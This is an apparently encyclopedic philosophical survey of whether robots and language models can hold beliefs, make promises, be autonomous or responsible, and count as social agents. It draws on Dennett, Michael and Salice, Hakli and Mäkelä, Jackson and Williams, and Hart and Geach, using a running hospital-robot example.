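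Answering questions about norms is different from following them while doing something else. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated robots controlled by language models in 550 scenarios, each with an everyday goal that the robot can reach with or without breaking a norm. The scene contains evidence that the norm applies, but the instructions don't mention the norm. The hospital robot is in a similar situation, since its orders don't mention doctors in conversation. A robot that passed would have picked out the relevant norm without a reminder. But it could have done so by grasping the norm, by predicting what would annoy people, or by repeating patterns from its training, and its behavior would look the same in each case.

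### Promises

The robot's sentence about three o'clock raises a different problem, because a promise creates a requirement that did not exist before. In *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, Michael and Salice (2016) start from a standard philosophical definition of commitment in the strict sense, as a relation between two agents and an action. One agent is obligated to perform the action because it has assured the other that it will and the other has acknowledged the assurance, under conditions of common knowledge. In their example, Susie has to fetch the children from school because she has told Jennifer that she will and Jennifer has accepted. If the nurse answers "Good, see you then", her exchange with the robot has the same form, but it is unclear whether the robot has given an assurance or only produced the words for one.

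Michael and Salice discuss an objection in the form of a dilemma. People who have committed themselves resist tempting alternatives, but a robot can't resist the option its program values most highly, so it seems unable to keep a commitment against temptation. If the engineers instead program it to value keeping its commitments most highly, one may doubt that it acts because of the commitment rather than simply because its program favours the action.

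This second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks. A colleague who keeps her word because she values it above an early finish is also doing what she values most, and we don't say that her promise plays no part. We should ask instead whether the assurance changes what the robot does. Suppose it receives a more urgent request at ten to three. If it gives its return extra weight because it has told the nurse to expect it, and warns her when it can't come, then the assurance functions partly as a promise. It is only an announcement if the robot would have made the same plans without speaking to her. Even a robot that gives its assurance this weight might not understand that the nurse is entitled to complain, and a realist may require that understanding as well.

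Michael and Salice leave open whether robots can make commitments in the strict sense. In *Joint commitments and group identification in human-robot interaction*, Salice and Michael (2017) discuss five problems that engineers could face in trying to build commitments into interactions between people and robots. According to Hakli and Seibt, Salice and Michael argue that full commitments between people and robots may be impossible, but that robots could still be designed to make people act as if commitments were in force. They also ask whether people could identify with a group that includes a robot, because a joint commitment needs a group to hold it.

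Michael and Salice want to bring about a "sense of commitment", which they define without mentioning promises. When one agent needs a contribution from another to reach a goal, the first has a sense that the second is committed to the extent that it expects the contribution because of that need. The second has a sense of being committed to the extent that it is motivated by the belief that the first expects the contribution. For example, two factory workers who have smoked together every afternoon for three years have made no agreement, but if one fails to turn up, the other may feel that she is owed an explanation. She will probably feel this more strongly if she has come to rely on her colleague's lighter.

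People can feel committed to a robot without believing that it can commit itself. Michael and Salice compare this to a man who picks up a ball while tidying, sees his dog run over, and feels obliged to play. The nurse could likewise make sure that the samples are ready at three because the robot will be waiting for them, even though she doesn't think she owes it anything. Michael and Salice suggest that such feelings could lead people to take their medicine after telling a robot nurse that they would, or to rely on a robot in a rescue. Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, add that people might be more patient with a faulty robot, stay alert when a robot works so smoothly that the task becomes dull, and make more effort to teach a robot.

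Michael and Salice discuss several ways of encouraging the feeling. In one experiment they report, four-year-olds could try for a small prize alone or a larger one that needed a partner's help. They chose the larger prize far more often if the partner had made eye contact with them. A robot might also use posture or tone of voice, or build a reputation for reliability. Rackham, a museum guide robot, made explicit agreements with visitors to show them round, checked that they were following, and waited if they fell behind.

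So far this concerns only what people attribute to the robot, which a realist can accept. But Michael and Salice also say that a robot itself has a sense of being committed if it is motivated to make its contribution at least partly because it "registers that the human agent expects it to". That comes very close to Brandl and Esken's middle stage, following a rule because others expect it. If registering an expectation requires only a working internal state of the kind that permissive realists accept as a belief, engineers could build a robot that reaches this stage. If it requires a real grasp of another person's mind, they would first have to work out how to give a robot that grasp.

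The nurse may also be entitled to expect things that nobody has promised her. Laitinen suggests that the normative side of social life need not involve commitments, and that dealings with social robots involve genuine normative expectations. The nurse can reasonably expect the robot to keep clear of the crash trolley whatever it has said. Whether the staff could make the robot's announcement binding just by treating it as binding depends on how far promises are statuses that people confer, which is a separate question from what the robot can do.

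### Autonomy and history

A robot that understood norms and kept its word might still not be responsible for what it did. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can perceive, learn and act without an operator. Hakli and Mäkelä mean something closer to self-government, which includes the ability to reflect critically on one's desires and values and to endorse or change them.

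Sceptics about robot responsibility usually point to a capacity that robots lack, such as consciousness or feeling, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by assuming for the sake of argument that engineers could build every capacity that moral agency requires, including emotions and critical reflection. They claim that such a robot might still not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how an agent acquired its capacities.

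They take this idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who describes two professors. Ann works twelve hours a day because she loves philosophy. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more to her. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on an agent's past.

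Mele says that an agent does not authentically possess a value or desire that is compelled, meaning roughly that the agent can't get rid of it and didn't arrange to be in that position. Hakli and Mäkelä apply this to robots in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). Without some built-in goal, a robot will do nothing, not even learn. In reinforcement learning, this goal is the reward function, which determines how much reward each outcome earns. Learning may produce behaviour that surprises the engineers, but it serves a goal that they chose and that the robot apparently can't discard. That goal is therefore compelled, which undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever it does because of the goal. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that robots, as products of engineering, can't be autonomous in the relevant sense. They add that, if so, robots can't be partly responsible as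 members of human-robot teams either.

An obvious reply is that people don't choose their genes or their upbringing. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that whether an outside cause undermines autonomy depends on the kind of cause. They imagine a boy whose domineering father, a soldier, passes on his values. The son becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about the killing, and eventually becomes a peace activist. His upbringing shaped him, but he could still reject the values it gave him. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot doing the same.

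The comparison is not quite fair, however. The son gives up his father's values but keeps his aversion to suffering, which is probably part of what changed his mind. He didn't choose that aversion and may be unable to lose it. A robot could similarly abandon goals that it had learned while keeping its reward function. Both the son and the robot may be able to change their learned values, and perhaps neither can change their deepest motives. Hakli and Mäkelä make the difficulty worse by saying that the source of compulsion need not be an agent, because evolution could then compel people just as engineers compel robots. The reward function is also a questionable example of a goal that a robot can't discard, because many systems stop using it once training is over and keep only what the training produced.

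*Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis, defends the relevance of an agent's history by focusing on the influence of other agents. It proposes that an agent is autonomous in an action only if the action's "causal source" is not something that another agent did. The causal source is, roughly, the earlier factor on which the action depends most reliably. Humans can meet this condition because evolution is not an agent. Most robots fail it because their actions depend most reliably on what their designers did. But the thesis denies that design always rules out autonomy. If designers set up an evolutionary process, and that process rather than their own choices was the causal source of the resulting robot's actions, the robot could be responsible for them.

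This answers the point about upbringing better than Hakli and Mäkelä do, but it relies heavily on whether someone directed the process. If a brain injury, rather than a dean, had replaced Beth's values with Ann's, many people would still hesitate to call the new values her own, even though no other agent had given them to her. If they are right to hesitate, the absence of a designer isn't enough for autonomy, and a robot produced by blind selection would also need something more.

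On either version, the argument is realist, since a robot's history does not depend on what anyone ascribes to it. But no one could settle the matter by examining the robot as it is now. Two robots might have identical programs, keep their appointments equally well and get the same score on every test of norms. If engineers had written one program line by line and an evolutionary process had produced the other, *Artificial Moral Agency* would allow that only the second robot might be responsible for missing a three o'clock appointment.

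## Can a robot have beliefs, or be social, because it can be interpreted that way?

Realists about belief look for something in the robot, such as a working map, a stake in the outcome or consciousness. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts instead with the person trying to predict it. He holds that a system has beliefs if one can predict its behaviour reliably, and in great quantity, by treating it as a rational agent. His account draws on two views of belief that philosophers tend to treat as the only options. On the first, whether a woman believes that there is milk in the fridge is a fact about her insides, like whether she has a virus, and an observer can guess at it. On the second, it is like whether she has style, and the answer depends on what the person asking cares about. For Dennett, whether treating a given robot as a rational agent predicts its behaviour is an objective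 matter, but one can find out only by trying it.

### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and what acts on it. A cook does this when predicting that a pot of water on a hot ring will boil, and an engineer could use the hospital robot's weight, its speed and the wetness of the floor to work out how far it will slide when it brakes. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its designers meant it to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, and a technician who has read the robot's manual can tell when it will leave for its charger. The design stance fails when the thing breaks down, so predicting what a clock full of liquid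 helium will do requires the physical stance.

A nurse who takes the intentional stance treats the robot as a rational agent, and she can do this without knowing its physics or reading its manual. She works out what it ought to believe, given where it has been, and what it ought to want, given what it is for. She then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. According to Dennett, she should assume that the robot believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. If it passed the east lift this morning and the lift was out of order, she should assume that it knows this and will take the west lift this afternoon. If she attributes a false belief to the robot, she has to explain how the error arose. For example, if it bumps into a glass door, she might say that it believed the way was clear because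 its scanner doesn't register glass. She starts by assuming that the robot is perfectly rational and lowers her estimate when her predictions fail.

The strategy works, at least a little, on a surprising range of things. Dennett mentions chess computers, thermostats, clams, and lightning. An electrician protected a water pump by thinking of lightning as wanting the best way to the ground. Dennett rules out a lectern, even though we could explain why it stays put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. His reason is that this interpretation gives us no new predictions, since we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to match.

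### Useful talk or real patterns

Many readers have taken Dennett to be an instrumentalist, and his early definition of an intentional system invites that reading. *Intentional Systems* (1971), his first article on the idea, defines such a system as one whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to it. Someone could accept that definition, apply it to a thermostat, and still hold that the thermostat believes nothing. But in *True Believers* Dennett says that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. Fernández Castro and colleagues adopt the instrumentalist reading for their own purposes, but acknowledge that Dennett has rejected it, citing his *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

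Dennett (1991) calls his position a mild realism and explains it in *Real Patterns* by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so nobody will find it by sawing the chair open. Dennett can also define useless points, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. A centre of gravity deserves to be taken seriously because it helps us to describe real forces clearly, and Dennett thinks beliefs deserve to be taken seriously because they help us to describe a real pattern in behaviour.

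Dennett borrows a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin to say when a pattern is real. One can always transmit a picture made of 900 black and white dots by listing the dots one at a time. This takes 900 bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the dots are random, no shorter description can reproduce the picture. If they form black bars with a few stray dots, one can send "ten black, then ten white, and so on", followed by a list of exceptions, which takes far fewer bits. As the number of stray dots increases, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than listing every dot. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

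We can apply the same test to the hospital robot, using invented numbers. Suppose it takes 10,000 steps in a day, and each step is one of four moves: ahead, left, right or wait. Each move takes two bits to record, so the full log takes 20,000 bits. We want to send this log to somebody who already has the day's delivery orders and a record of who and what stood where. Instead of listing the moves, we could write that the robot wants to deliver each order on time without disturbing people, and that it believes whatever its scanner has been in a position to detect. Stating this precisely enough to predict a move for every step might take 1,500 bits. If 300 of those predictions were wrong, we would also have to send corrections. Identifying one step among 10,000 takes 14 bits and correcting it takes two more, so the corrections would take 4,800 bits. The total is 6,300 bits, less than a third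 of the full log. The pattern is therefore real by Dennett's test, and it would still be real with as many as 1,156 mistakes.

An engineer could send the planner's program instead. Suppose that the program takes 12,000 bits and gets only 20 steps a day wrong, when a wheel slips. Ten days contain 100,000 steps, so picking out each wrong step takes 17 bits. Over that period the program and its corrections are shorter than the other description, although they were longer over one day.

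| Description (invented figures) | Mistakes per day | Bits for one day | Bits for ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete listing | 0 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Beliefs and desires | 300 | 6,300 | 58,500 |
| The planner's program | 20 | 12,320 | 15,800 |

The program is the longer of the two descriptions for a one-day log because the program itself is long. It becomes the shorter one over ten days because it makes few mistakes and we have to send it only once. Both descriptions are always shorter than the complete listing, so both describe real patterns, and we don't have to choose between them under Dennett's test. But the best interpretation of the robot can't just be the shortest description of whatever log we have, because then whether the robot had beliefs would depend on how many days the log covered.

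Compressible behaviour is not enough for having beliefs either. A log of the lectern's movements compresses extremely well to "it stayed put", and adding beliefs only makes the description longer. Attributing beliefs is justified only if it shortens the description or makes the prediction possible. Bennett makes a related demand in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. Bennett doubts that physiology will reveal anything that unites these episodes and sets them apart from the rest of the animal's behaviour, but saying that the animal wants food does unite them.

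The hospital robot may meet this demand poorly. If a single routine for avoiding marked regions takes it round the doctors, past a family at a bedside and clear of a queue, the program already unites these cases. Oddly, we would have more reason to say that a robot wants not to disturb people if its engineers had written a separate routine for each case. Realists who look for one internal state that serves many purposes would say the opposite.

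Jerry Fodor, a realist of this kind, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour matches structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett expects some version of this to be true of people, but he treats it as a further claim that might have been false. He points out that the principles of aerodynamics explain the design of a bird's wing, although the wing contains no statement of them. For Dennett, then, an inspector who opened the robot and found nothing that meant "do not disturb" would not have refuted the nurse's description. He can still distinguish this robot from the one that follows a magnetic strip, because the nurse's description would need many more exceptions to fit the second robot once the doctors stood somewhere else.

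### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine to show that the right behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. Suppose programmers write down and store every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour. Whenever somebody types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It would talk as sensibly as its programmers, and we could predict it just as well by taking the intentional stance, but Block thought it had no intelligence at all because it only looks up its replies.

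Nobody could build this machine. If a visitor has a thousand sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation in which she speaks twenty times can go 10^60 ways, and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. Dennett argues more generally that as a system perceives and does more, the number of cases it has to deal with grows so fast that no brain or computer could deal with them all without some compact and flexible way of representing the world. We can therefore infer a good deal about what is inside a system if its behaviour is rich enough.

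That is a good reason to trust behaviour as evidence, but Block was attacking a definition. If having beliefs just is behaving as the intentional stance predicts, Block's machine would have beliefs if it existed. An interpretivist can accept this result and say we are reluctant to do so because we have never met such a machine. She can also require the interpretation to cover how the machine produces its answers, but then she has to look inside it, which gives up part of what made her view distinctive. Or she can say that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, as the tact of a remotely steered robot belongs to the technician. This seems the most natural response, but it makes belief depend on where the behaviour comes from.

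A lookup table is practical for small tasks. If the hospital robot served four floors and spoke six sentences, its designers could store a move for every combination of floor, hour and battery level, and the nurse might never notice. But describing that robot in terms of beliefs would be little simpler than listing the table, because the table would be short. Systems that combine table lookup with a more general method are harder to judge.

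### Interpretations that fit equally well

Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many mistakes, while Brown uses a complicated one that accounts for some of what Jones treats as noise. Both get rich, and there may be no reason to say that only one of them has found the real pattern. Two interpretations of a person could likewise predict her about equally well, and better than any others, while ascribing different beliefs to her. Dennett accepts that there would then be no fact about which beliefs she has. He denies that this is subjectivism, because it is an objective fact that the two interpretations do equally well.

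He thinks the problem hardly ever arises in practice for people. He borrows a comparison with codebreaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated solutions both make sense of it. A thermostat is like a very short message. We may say it believes the room is too cold, but it has no concept of cold, and the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if we connected it to different parts. Suppose engineers gave it eyes to see people shivering, ears to hear complaints, and the job of buying the fuel. Each addition would leave fewer other jobs it could do unchanged and give us more reason to say its states were about heat.

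We can use this to ask how much the hospital robot believes. The nurse says it believes the doctors are talking and doesn't want to interrupt them. The engineer says it believes a certain region carries a high penalty and wants a route with a low total penalty. If the planner worked just as well in a warehouse where patches of wet paint were marked the way the hospital marked conversations, then nothing in it was specifically about conversation, and the nurse has read too much into it. Her interpretation would be more plausible if the robot listened for voices, noticed when two people had stopped talking and were only waiting for the lift, and lowered its own voice as it passed.

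So rival interpretations are more of a problem for simple robots than for people, and they mostly limit how specific a robot's beliefs can be. It can be clearly true that a robot believes its way is blocked, even if there is no clear fact about whether it believes that a conversation is blocking it.

### Whose predictions count

The nurse needs the intentional stance to predict the robot, but an engineer who knows the program may not. It would be strange if the robot therefore had beliefs for her but not for him. Dennett agrees that this would be intolerable, and admits that his earlier writing sometimes suggested it. He answers with the philosopher Robert Nozick's story about Martians who can predict everything we do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and foresee every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But the market would have responded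 in the same way if he had used other words, or if someone else had placed the order. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern, however good their predictions are.

Whether the stance would work therefore doesn't depend on the observer, even though only some observers need it. Dennett makes a similar point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule based on how many of their neighbours are on. Anyone can calculate exactly what each cell will do next. In principle, one could also arrange some ten trillion cells into a computer that played chess. An observer who realised this could predict the grid by looking for the best chess move instead of calculating trillions of cells over many generations. So the pattern remains even when an observer knows the mechanism completely, and "it is only following its program" is a poor objection to saying that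 a robot has beliefs.

On Dennett's account, belief still depends partly on observers. He says a pattern is by definition a candidate for recognition, and that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns we miss. The robot's log contains more real patterns than anyone will ever care about, and our interests help explain why we pick out this one and call it belief. According to Dennett, Richard Rorty went further and held that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.

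On Dennett's view, a robot can have beliefs even if nobody ascribes any to it, because the relevant patterns exist whether or not anyone observes them. A realist might argue that this makes him a realist too. But for Dennett, having a belief still consists in being interpretable in a certain way, and realists such as Fodor and Searle deny that this is enough.

### Language models

Language models give an interpretivist far more behaviour to interpret than the hospital robot does. She has no reason to dismiss them because of their material or because their training consists largely of predicting text. She will ask how well attributing beliefs and desires to a model predicts its behaviour across many conversations, and how many exceptions there are. Suppose a model says Canberra is the capital of Australia, corrects a user who says it is Sydney, and sends a traveller who needs to visit Parliament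 to Canberra. Saying that it believes Canberra is the capital summarises all three responses. If it instead agrees with whichever city the user suggests, the exceptions multiply, and at some point there is no fact about what it believes. Dennett says the same about people who seem to deceive themselves or to hold contradictory beliefs.

Dung suggested that we best predict a sufficiently complex language model by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. A rival interpretation could be that it wants to help the person it is talking to. This second description is more useful in practice for a model with further training as an assistant, because most people can guess what a helpful answer would be and almost nobody can work out which word is most probable. The first is better for a model without that training, because it will continue an insult as readily as a helpful answer.

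It is also unclear what the interpreter is interpreting. The same model can play a patient tutor in one conversation and a rude pirate in another. A description of the pirate's beliefs and desires predicts the second conversation well but not the first. To predict both, the interpreter would have to describe the model as a whole, perhaps as wanting to play whatever part the user gives it. The two descriptions are compatible if one is about the character and the other about the model, but then "Does it believe this?" may have different answers depending on whether "it" refers to the character or the model.

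The thermostat comparison raises the question of what a model's states are about. A model that only reads and writes text has one narrow connection with the world, which might seem too little to make its states about rivers or taxes. McCarthy's point about codes counts against this, because an alternative reading of the model's words would have to make sense of an enormous number of sentences. A critic can answer that the sentences make sense together because the people who wrote the training text knew about rivers and taxes, so the meaning is theirs. Dennett's account suggests that this objection weakens as engineers connect models to cameras, instruments and other software, because a wrong reading would then show in more places.

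A model that has memorised the solution to a famous riddle is like a small version of Block's machine, because it looks up the answer to that riddle. If someone changes a detail so that the solution no longer works and the model still gives it, its answer doesn't fit the belief the interpreter attributed to it, and she has a reason to withdraw that attribution. She has no such reason if the model adjusts its answer.

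### The social stance

Explaining even ordinary social behaviour by beliefs and desires can take a long time. Fernández Castro and colleagues describe a tired man who is hurrying to an office early in the morning and suddenly stops at a red light. The simpler explanation is that he has a job, his company expects him at eight, and there is a rule about red lights. If we instead supposed that he stops because he enjoys looking at red lights, we would have to suppose that everybody else in the street enjoys it too. Fernández Castro and colleagues use the term "social stance" for explaining and predicting behaviour by norms, roles and institutions. They say that if taking this stance consistently improves our predictions of a robot, we may consider the robot a social agent.

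The first of their five requirements is again that the intentional stance applies, and the hospital robot meets it. The robot also meets the second, sensitivity to other agents, if it treats two doctors differently from two parked beds. This second requirement is easy to meet, since even people who unconsciously fall into rhythm with each other satisfy it. The robot does poorly on the third, a tendency to seek out interaction, because it speaks to the nurse only when it has something to tell her.

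The remaining requirements concern norms. Fernández Castro and colleagues require an understanding of social expectations because they think, following earlier work, that people rarely coordinate by working out each other's thoughts and more often rely on shared rules and scripts. This requirement is modest enough that an animal that responds to what is appropriate in its group might meet it. The last requirement is to respond to broken norms, for example by reprimanding someone, getting angry or refusing to cooperate. The hospital robot does none of these.

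Fernández Castro and colleagues treat the five requirements as necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal social agency, so by their standard the robot isn't a social agent. Yet talk of norms helps the nurse predict where the robot will go, and helping with prediction was what justified the social stance. The two tests can give different results because a robot may be sensitive to one norm but indifferent to company and to other people's manners. Social vocabulary then helps the nurse predict some of its behaviour but misleads her about the rest. She might, for example, expect the robot to mind when people push past it. Fernández Castro and colleagues recognise this danger, observing that we tend to attribute social capacities in bundles, so a cheerful greeting from a smartphone can lead its owner to try to make eye contact with it. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two tests is to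 require the social stance to succeed across the whole bundle, and to treat the five requirements as a list of where it must succeed.

So they could have followed Dennett and said that a robot that meets all five requirements really is social. They prefer the instrumentalist reading partly because it gives them a concept that covers people, animals and robots, whatever mechanisms produce their behaviour. It also leaves designers free to try mechanisms that psychologists haven't found in people. A mild realist could have both advantages, since Dennett's patterns don't depend on a particular mechanism either. Their more distinctive reasons are that they want to speak of "social robots" without suggesting that the robots are social in the sense people are, and that they hope to encourage robots that are socially competent without engaging people's emotions.

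They leave consciousness off the list because it doesn't show in behaviour, and refer to the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that acts like a person and feels nothing. This reasoning fits badly with their remark that a social agent should, at least in some cases, find interaction intrinsically rewarding, since that is also hard to see from behaviour. One could take away everything else the robot gains from people and see whether it still approached them, but a robot that its engineers had set to approach people on a timer would do so too.

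### Face and levels of abstraction

Jackson and Williams started from how human-robot interaction researchers already use the term "social agent". They found that these researchers apply it to robots and on-screen characters, to machines that run themselves and machines under remote control, and to some that cannot speak. Requiring intentions would exclude many of these, and users can't observe a robot's intentions. Jackson and Williams therefore adopt an account of agency from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. An agent is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without a direct prompt from outside. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it goes from one state to the next, which is roughly what learning is.

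Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of observable features one considers. At the user's level, these include the robot's movements, speech and appearance. The nurse sees the robot set off on its own and, after a week of finding a door locked, take another route, so at her level it is an agent. At the developer's level, the features include the algorithms. Fixed rules govern the robot's learning too, and only its stored state has changed, so at this level it is not adaptable and not an agent. Jackson and Williams make this claim about most current robot control systems, including those that use deep neural networks.

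They add an architecture level for people who know which parts control a robot but not how each part works. SnackBot, a robot that delivered snacks for several months, shows why this level is useful. It moved by itself, but a human operator chose its destinations and picked its remarks from prepared scripts. To the people who ordered snacks, it was a social agent. Someone who knew only that there was an operator could not call the robot an agent in its own right, although the robot and the operator together might be one.

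An agent is social, on this theory, if it can affect somebody's face. Negative face is a person's claim to act freely without others imposing on her, and positive face is her self-image and her wish that others approve of it. A request threatens the first and an insult threatens the second. Jackson and Williams quote a formula by Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who developed politeness theory, for the weight of a threat to face:

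W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

D is the social distance between the speaker S and the hearer H, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is in that culture and situation. When the robot asks people to step aside, the imposition may be equally small for everyone, but the request weighs more if the hearer is a consultant visiting from another hospital than if he is a porter who meets the robot every day. Jackson and Williams use the formula to show what face depends on, and don't think anybody can measure these quantities precisely.

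The sentence "I will be back at three" also affects face, because a commitment puts some pressure on the hearer, in this case to have the samples ready. It is less clear whether the detour does. It spares the doctors an interruption, but the robot isn't obviously addressing them. Jackson and Williams conclude that the distance a self-driving car keeps from the car in front has no bearing on face, partly because any influence it has on other drivers is incidental and unintentional. This reason is awkward for them, since they left intentions out of their definition on the grounds that users can't observe them.

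On the levels-of-abstraction account, the robot is an agent for the nurse but not for the engineer who knows more about it, which is very close to what Dennett found intolerable. Yet once we have fixed which features to consider, whether the robot meets the conditions for agency is a matter of fact, not opinion, and a nurse who insists that it is only a trolley is wrong at her own level of abstraction. Jackson and Williams similarly reject the suggestion that people can turn dolls and axes into social agents by imagining them as such, because a social agent has to behave in the right way.

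Jackson and Williams's account of the developer's level is less convincing. They concede that if physics determines everything our molecules do, there is also a level at which people are not agents, but they set that level aside because it is useless for discussing agency. If no robot ever qualified as an agent at the developer's level, a roboticist could set that level aside for the same reason. Jackson and Williams reply in effect that future machines could be as adaptable as people. But it is hard to see what would show this, since any program that learns does so by some rule, and presumably brains do too.

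### What the verdicts assert

At the nurse's level, the hospital robot is a social agent for Jackson and Williams but not for Fernández Castro and colleagues. They could agree completely about what the robot does. Jackson and Williams ask whether it can do something that affects people's face, and it does this whenever it asks somebody to move. Fernández Castro and colleagues also want it to take an interest in people and to help keep them to their norms. The verdicts would be closer if the robot stopped by the nurses' station at quiet times, and said "They are talking, could you go round?" when a visitor was about to walk between two people. A single stored remark would help only a little, though, because people can break the same norm in ways that the engineers never listed.

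The sentence "it is a social agent" also means different things in the two theories. For Fernández Castro and colleagues, it means that norms and roles belong in a good explanation of what the robot does. An interpretivist who extended Dennett's view to sociality would go further and say that the robot is literally social, because being social is just behaving in ways that such explanations fit. For Jackson and Williams, it means that the robot meets certain conditions given what a particular kind of observer can see.

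None of these claims implies that the robot feels anything. Jackson and Williams separate agency from responsibility, so calling the robot a social agent does not by itself make it a fit target for blame. Nor does it imply that the robot has face of its own to lose. They call something that has face a social patient. A robot programmed to respond badly to insults and well to praise would be a social patient at the user's level but not at the developer's.

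It is also doubtful that interpretation can create the obligation in a promise. In the social stance, we use norms to predict and explain what people do, as when we say that a man will stop because the light is red. But the norm still applies to him if he drives through the light and the prediction is wrong. We can then observe how other people react to him, but that is a fact about them. Similarly, the nurse may predict with complete confidence that the robot will be back at three and still not know whether it would be breaking its word if it stayed away.

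## Are "person" and "promise" descriptions, or statuses that people confer?

Someone who says that a robot broke its word is both reporting what happened and accusing the robot. H. L. A. Hart thought that much of our ordinary talk about actions works this way. In "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949), he claimed that people use "he did it" mainly to ascribe responsibility rather than to describe what happened, just as they use "I did it" to confess and "you did it" to accuse.

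Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, sets out Hart's argument, which starts from how we take such sentences back. Suppose we see Smith's hand strike a woman, and we say that Smith hit her. We then learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, that she was about to attack him, that a bully forced him to do it, or that he is mad. Hart says that in each case we would no longer say "he did it" without qualification, although nothing we saw has turned out to be false. He concludes that our sentence did more than report what we saw. It ascribed liability to Smith because of what we saw, and the excuse defeats that ascription.

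Hart took this idea from contract law. An English law student learns that a contract needs at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance, consideration (roughly, something given in return) and sometimes a written memorandum. To understand contracts fully, she must also learn which exceptions can follow the word "unless", because a contract may fail even when all these conditions hold. Hart called such concepts "defeasible" and argued that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions can define them.

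A nurse who finds samples all over the floor might likewise say that the robot did it, and take this back if she learned that a visitor had shoved the robot or that a technician was steering it. But she would also stop blaming a falling branch if she learned that somebody had thrown it. Unlike a branch, Smith can also be excused because of what he knew, feared or was trying to do. If we would never consider such an excuse for the robot, we are probably using "did it" only to say what caused the mess.

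### Geach's objections

The philosopher Peter Geach gave ascriptivism its name and tried to refute it. In *Ascriptivism*, Geach (1960) argues that the theory seems plausible only because its examples are badly chosen. Most of what people do calls for neither blame nor excuse. Someone who says that the nurse made a pot of tea, for example, is not holding her responsible for it.

Geach adds that even where blame is at stake, it is a separate matter from whether the act was voluntary. In his story, a community punishes even accidental killing with death. A man falls out of a coconut palm and breaks a bystander's neck, and the dead man's brother demands his life. The chief tells the brother to climb the tree and fall on the culprit in the same way. The brother declines. He may still think the man ought to die, but his reluctance shows that he understands the difference between falling on somebody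 deliberately and falling by accident.

His other objection concerns sentences that contain a claim without asserting it. We can apply it to the robot with a short argument:

- If the robot promised, the patient may complain.
- The robot promised.
- So the patient may complain.

A hospital lawyer could accept the first line while believing that no robot can promise anything. She isn't holding the robot to its word, because she hasn't said that it gave its word. The conclusion plainly follows from the two lines, so "promised" must mean the same in both. If saying "the robot promised" meant only holding the robot to something, the words would mean one thing in the second line and something else in the first, and the conclusion would not follow. Geach concludes that we can't explain what such a word means by pointing to what people do when they apply it to somebody.

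He prefers what he calls the natural view, that ascribing an act to an agent describes how the act was caused. He admits that he has no adequate account of this kind of causation, which he describes by saying that we "knowingly give rise to" what we do. His view puts him on the realist side about robots, because whether a robot knowingly gave rise to something depends on the robot. The word "knowingly" also raises again the disagreements about what a robot would need in order to know something.

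Hart accepted the criticism. He left the essay out of his 1968 collection, citing Geach among his reasons, and twenty years later told an interviewer that its central claim was wrong.

### What survives of Hart's claim

Duarte d'Almeida thinks Hart should not have given in to Geach's objections. Hart had observed that people who say "he did it" typically ascribe responsibility, and he also held that we can't explain the sentence's meaning as we would explain a description. Geach shows that the observation doesn't establish the claim about meaning, but Hart had a separate reason for that claim, based on his view that the concept of an action, like that of a contract, is defeasible. He never suggested that "contract" gets its meaning from something judges do in uttering it, so his argument about contracts did not depend on what speakers are doing. He meant his argument about actions to work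 the same way.

This defence rescues less than an ascriptivist about robots might want. It preserves only the claim that "he did it" has no complete definition, which is also true of many plain descriptions. For example, a mountain road is passable if it is dry and wide enough, unless there has been a rockfall, or a bridge is down, and so on. Nobody thinks the community confers passability on the road, even though the list of exceptions could never be completed. Hart concluded that "he did it" was not descriptive because, as Duarte d'Almeida points out, he failed to distinguish being descriptive from being definable by necessary and sufficient conditions. Duarte d'Almeida leaves open whether Hart's essay was worth retracting on other grounds, and accepts that any theory of this type must still explain what words mean in "if" clauses.

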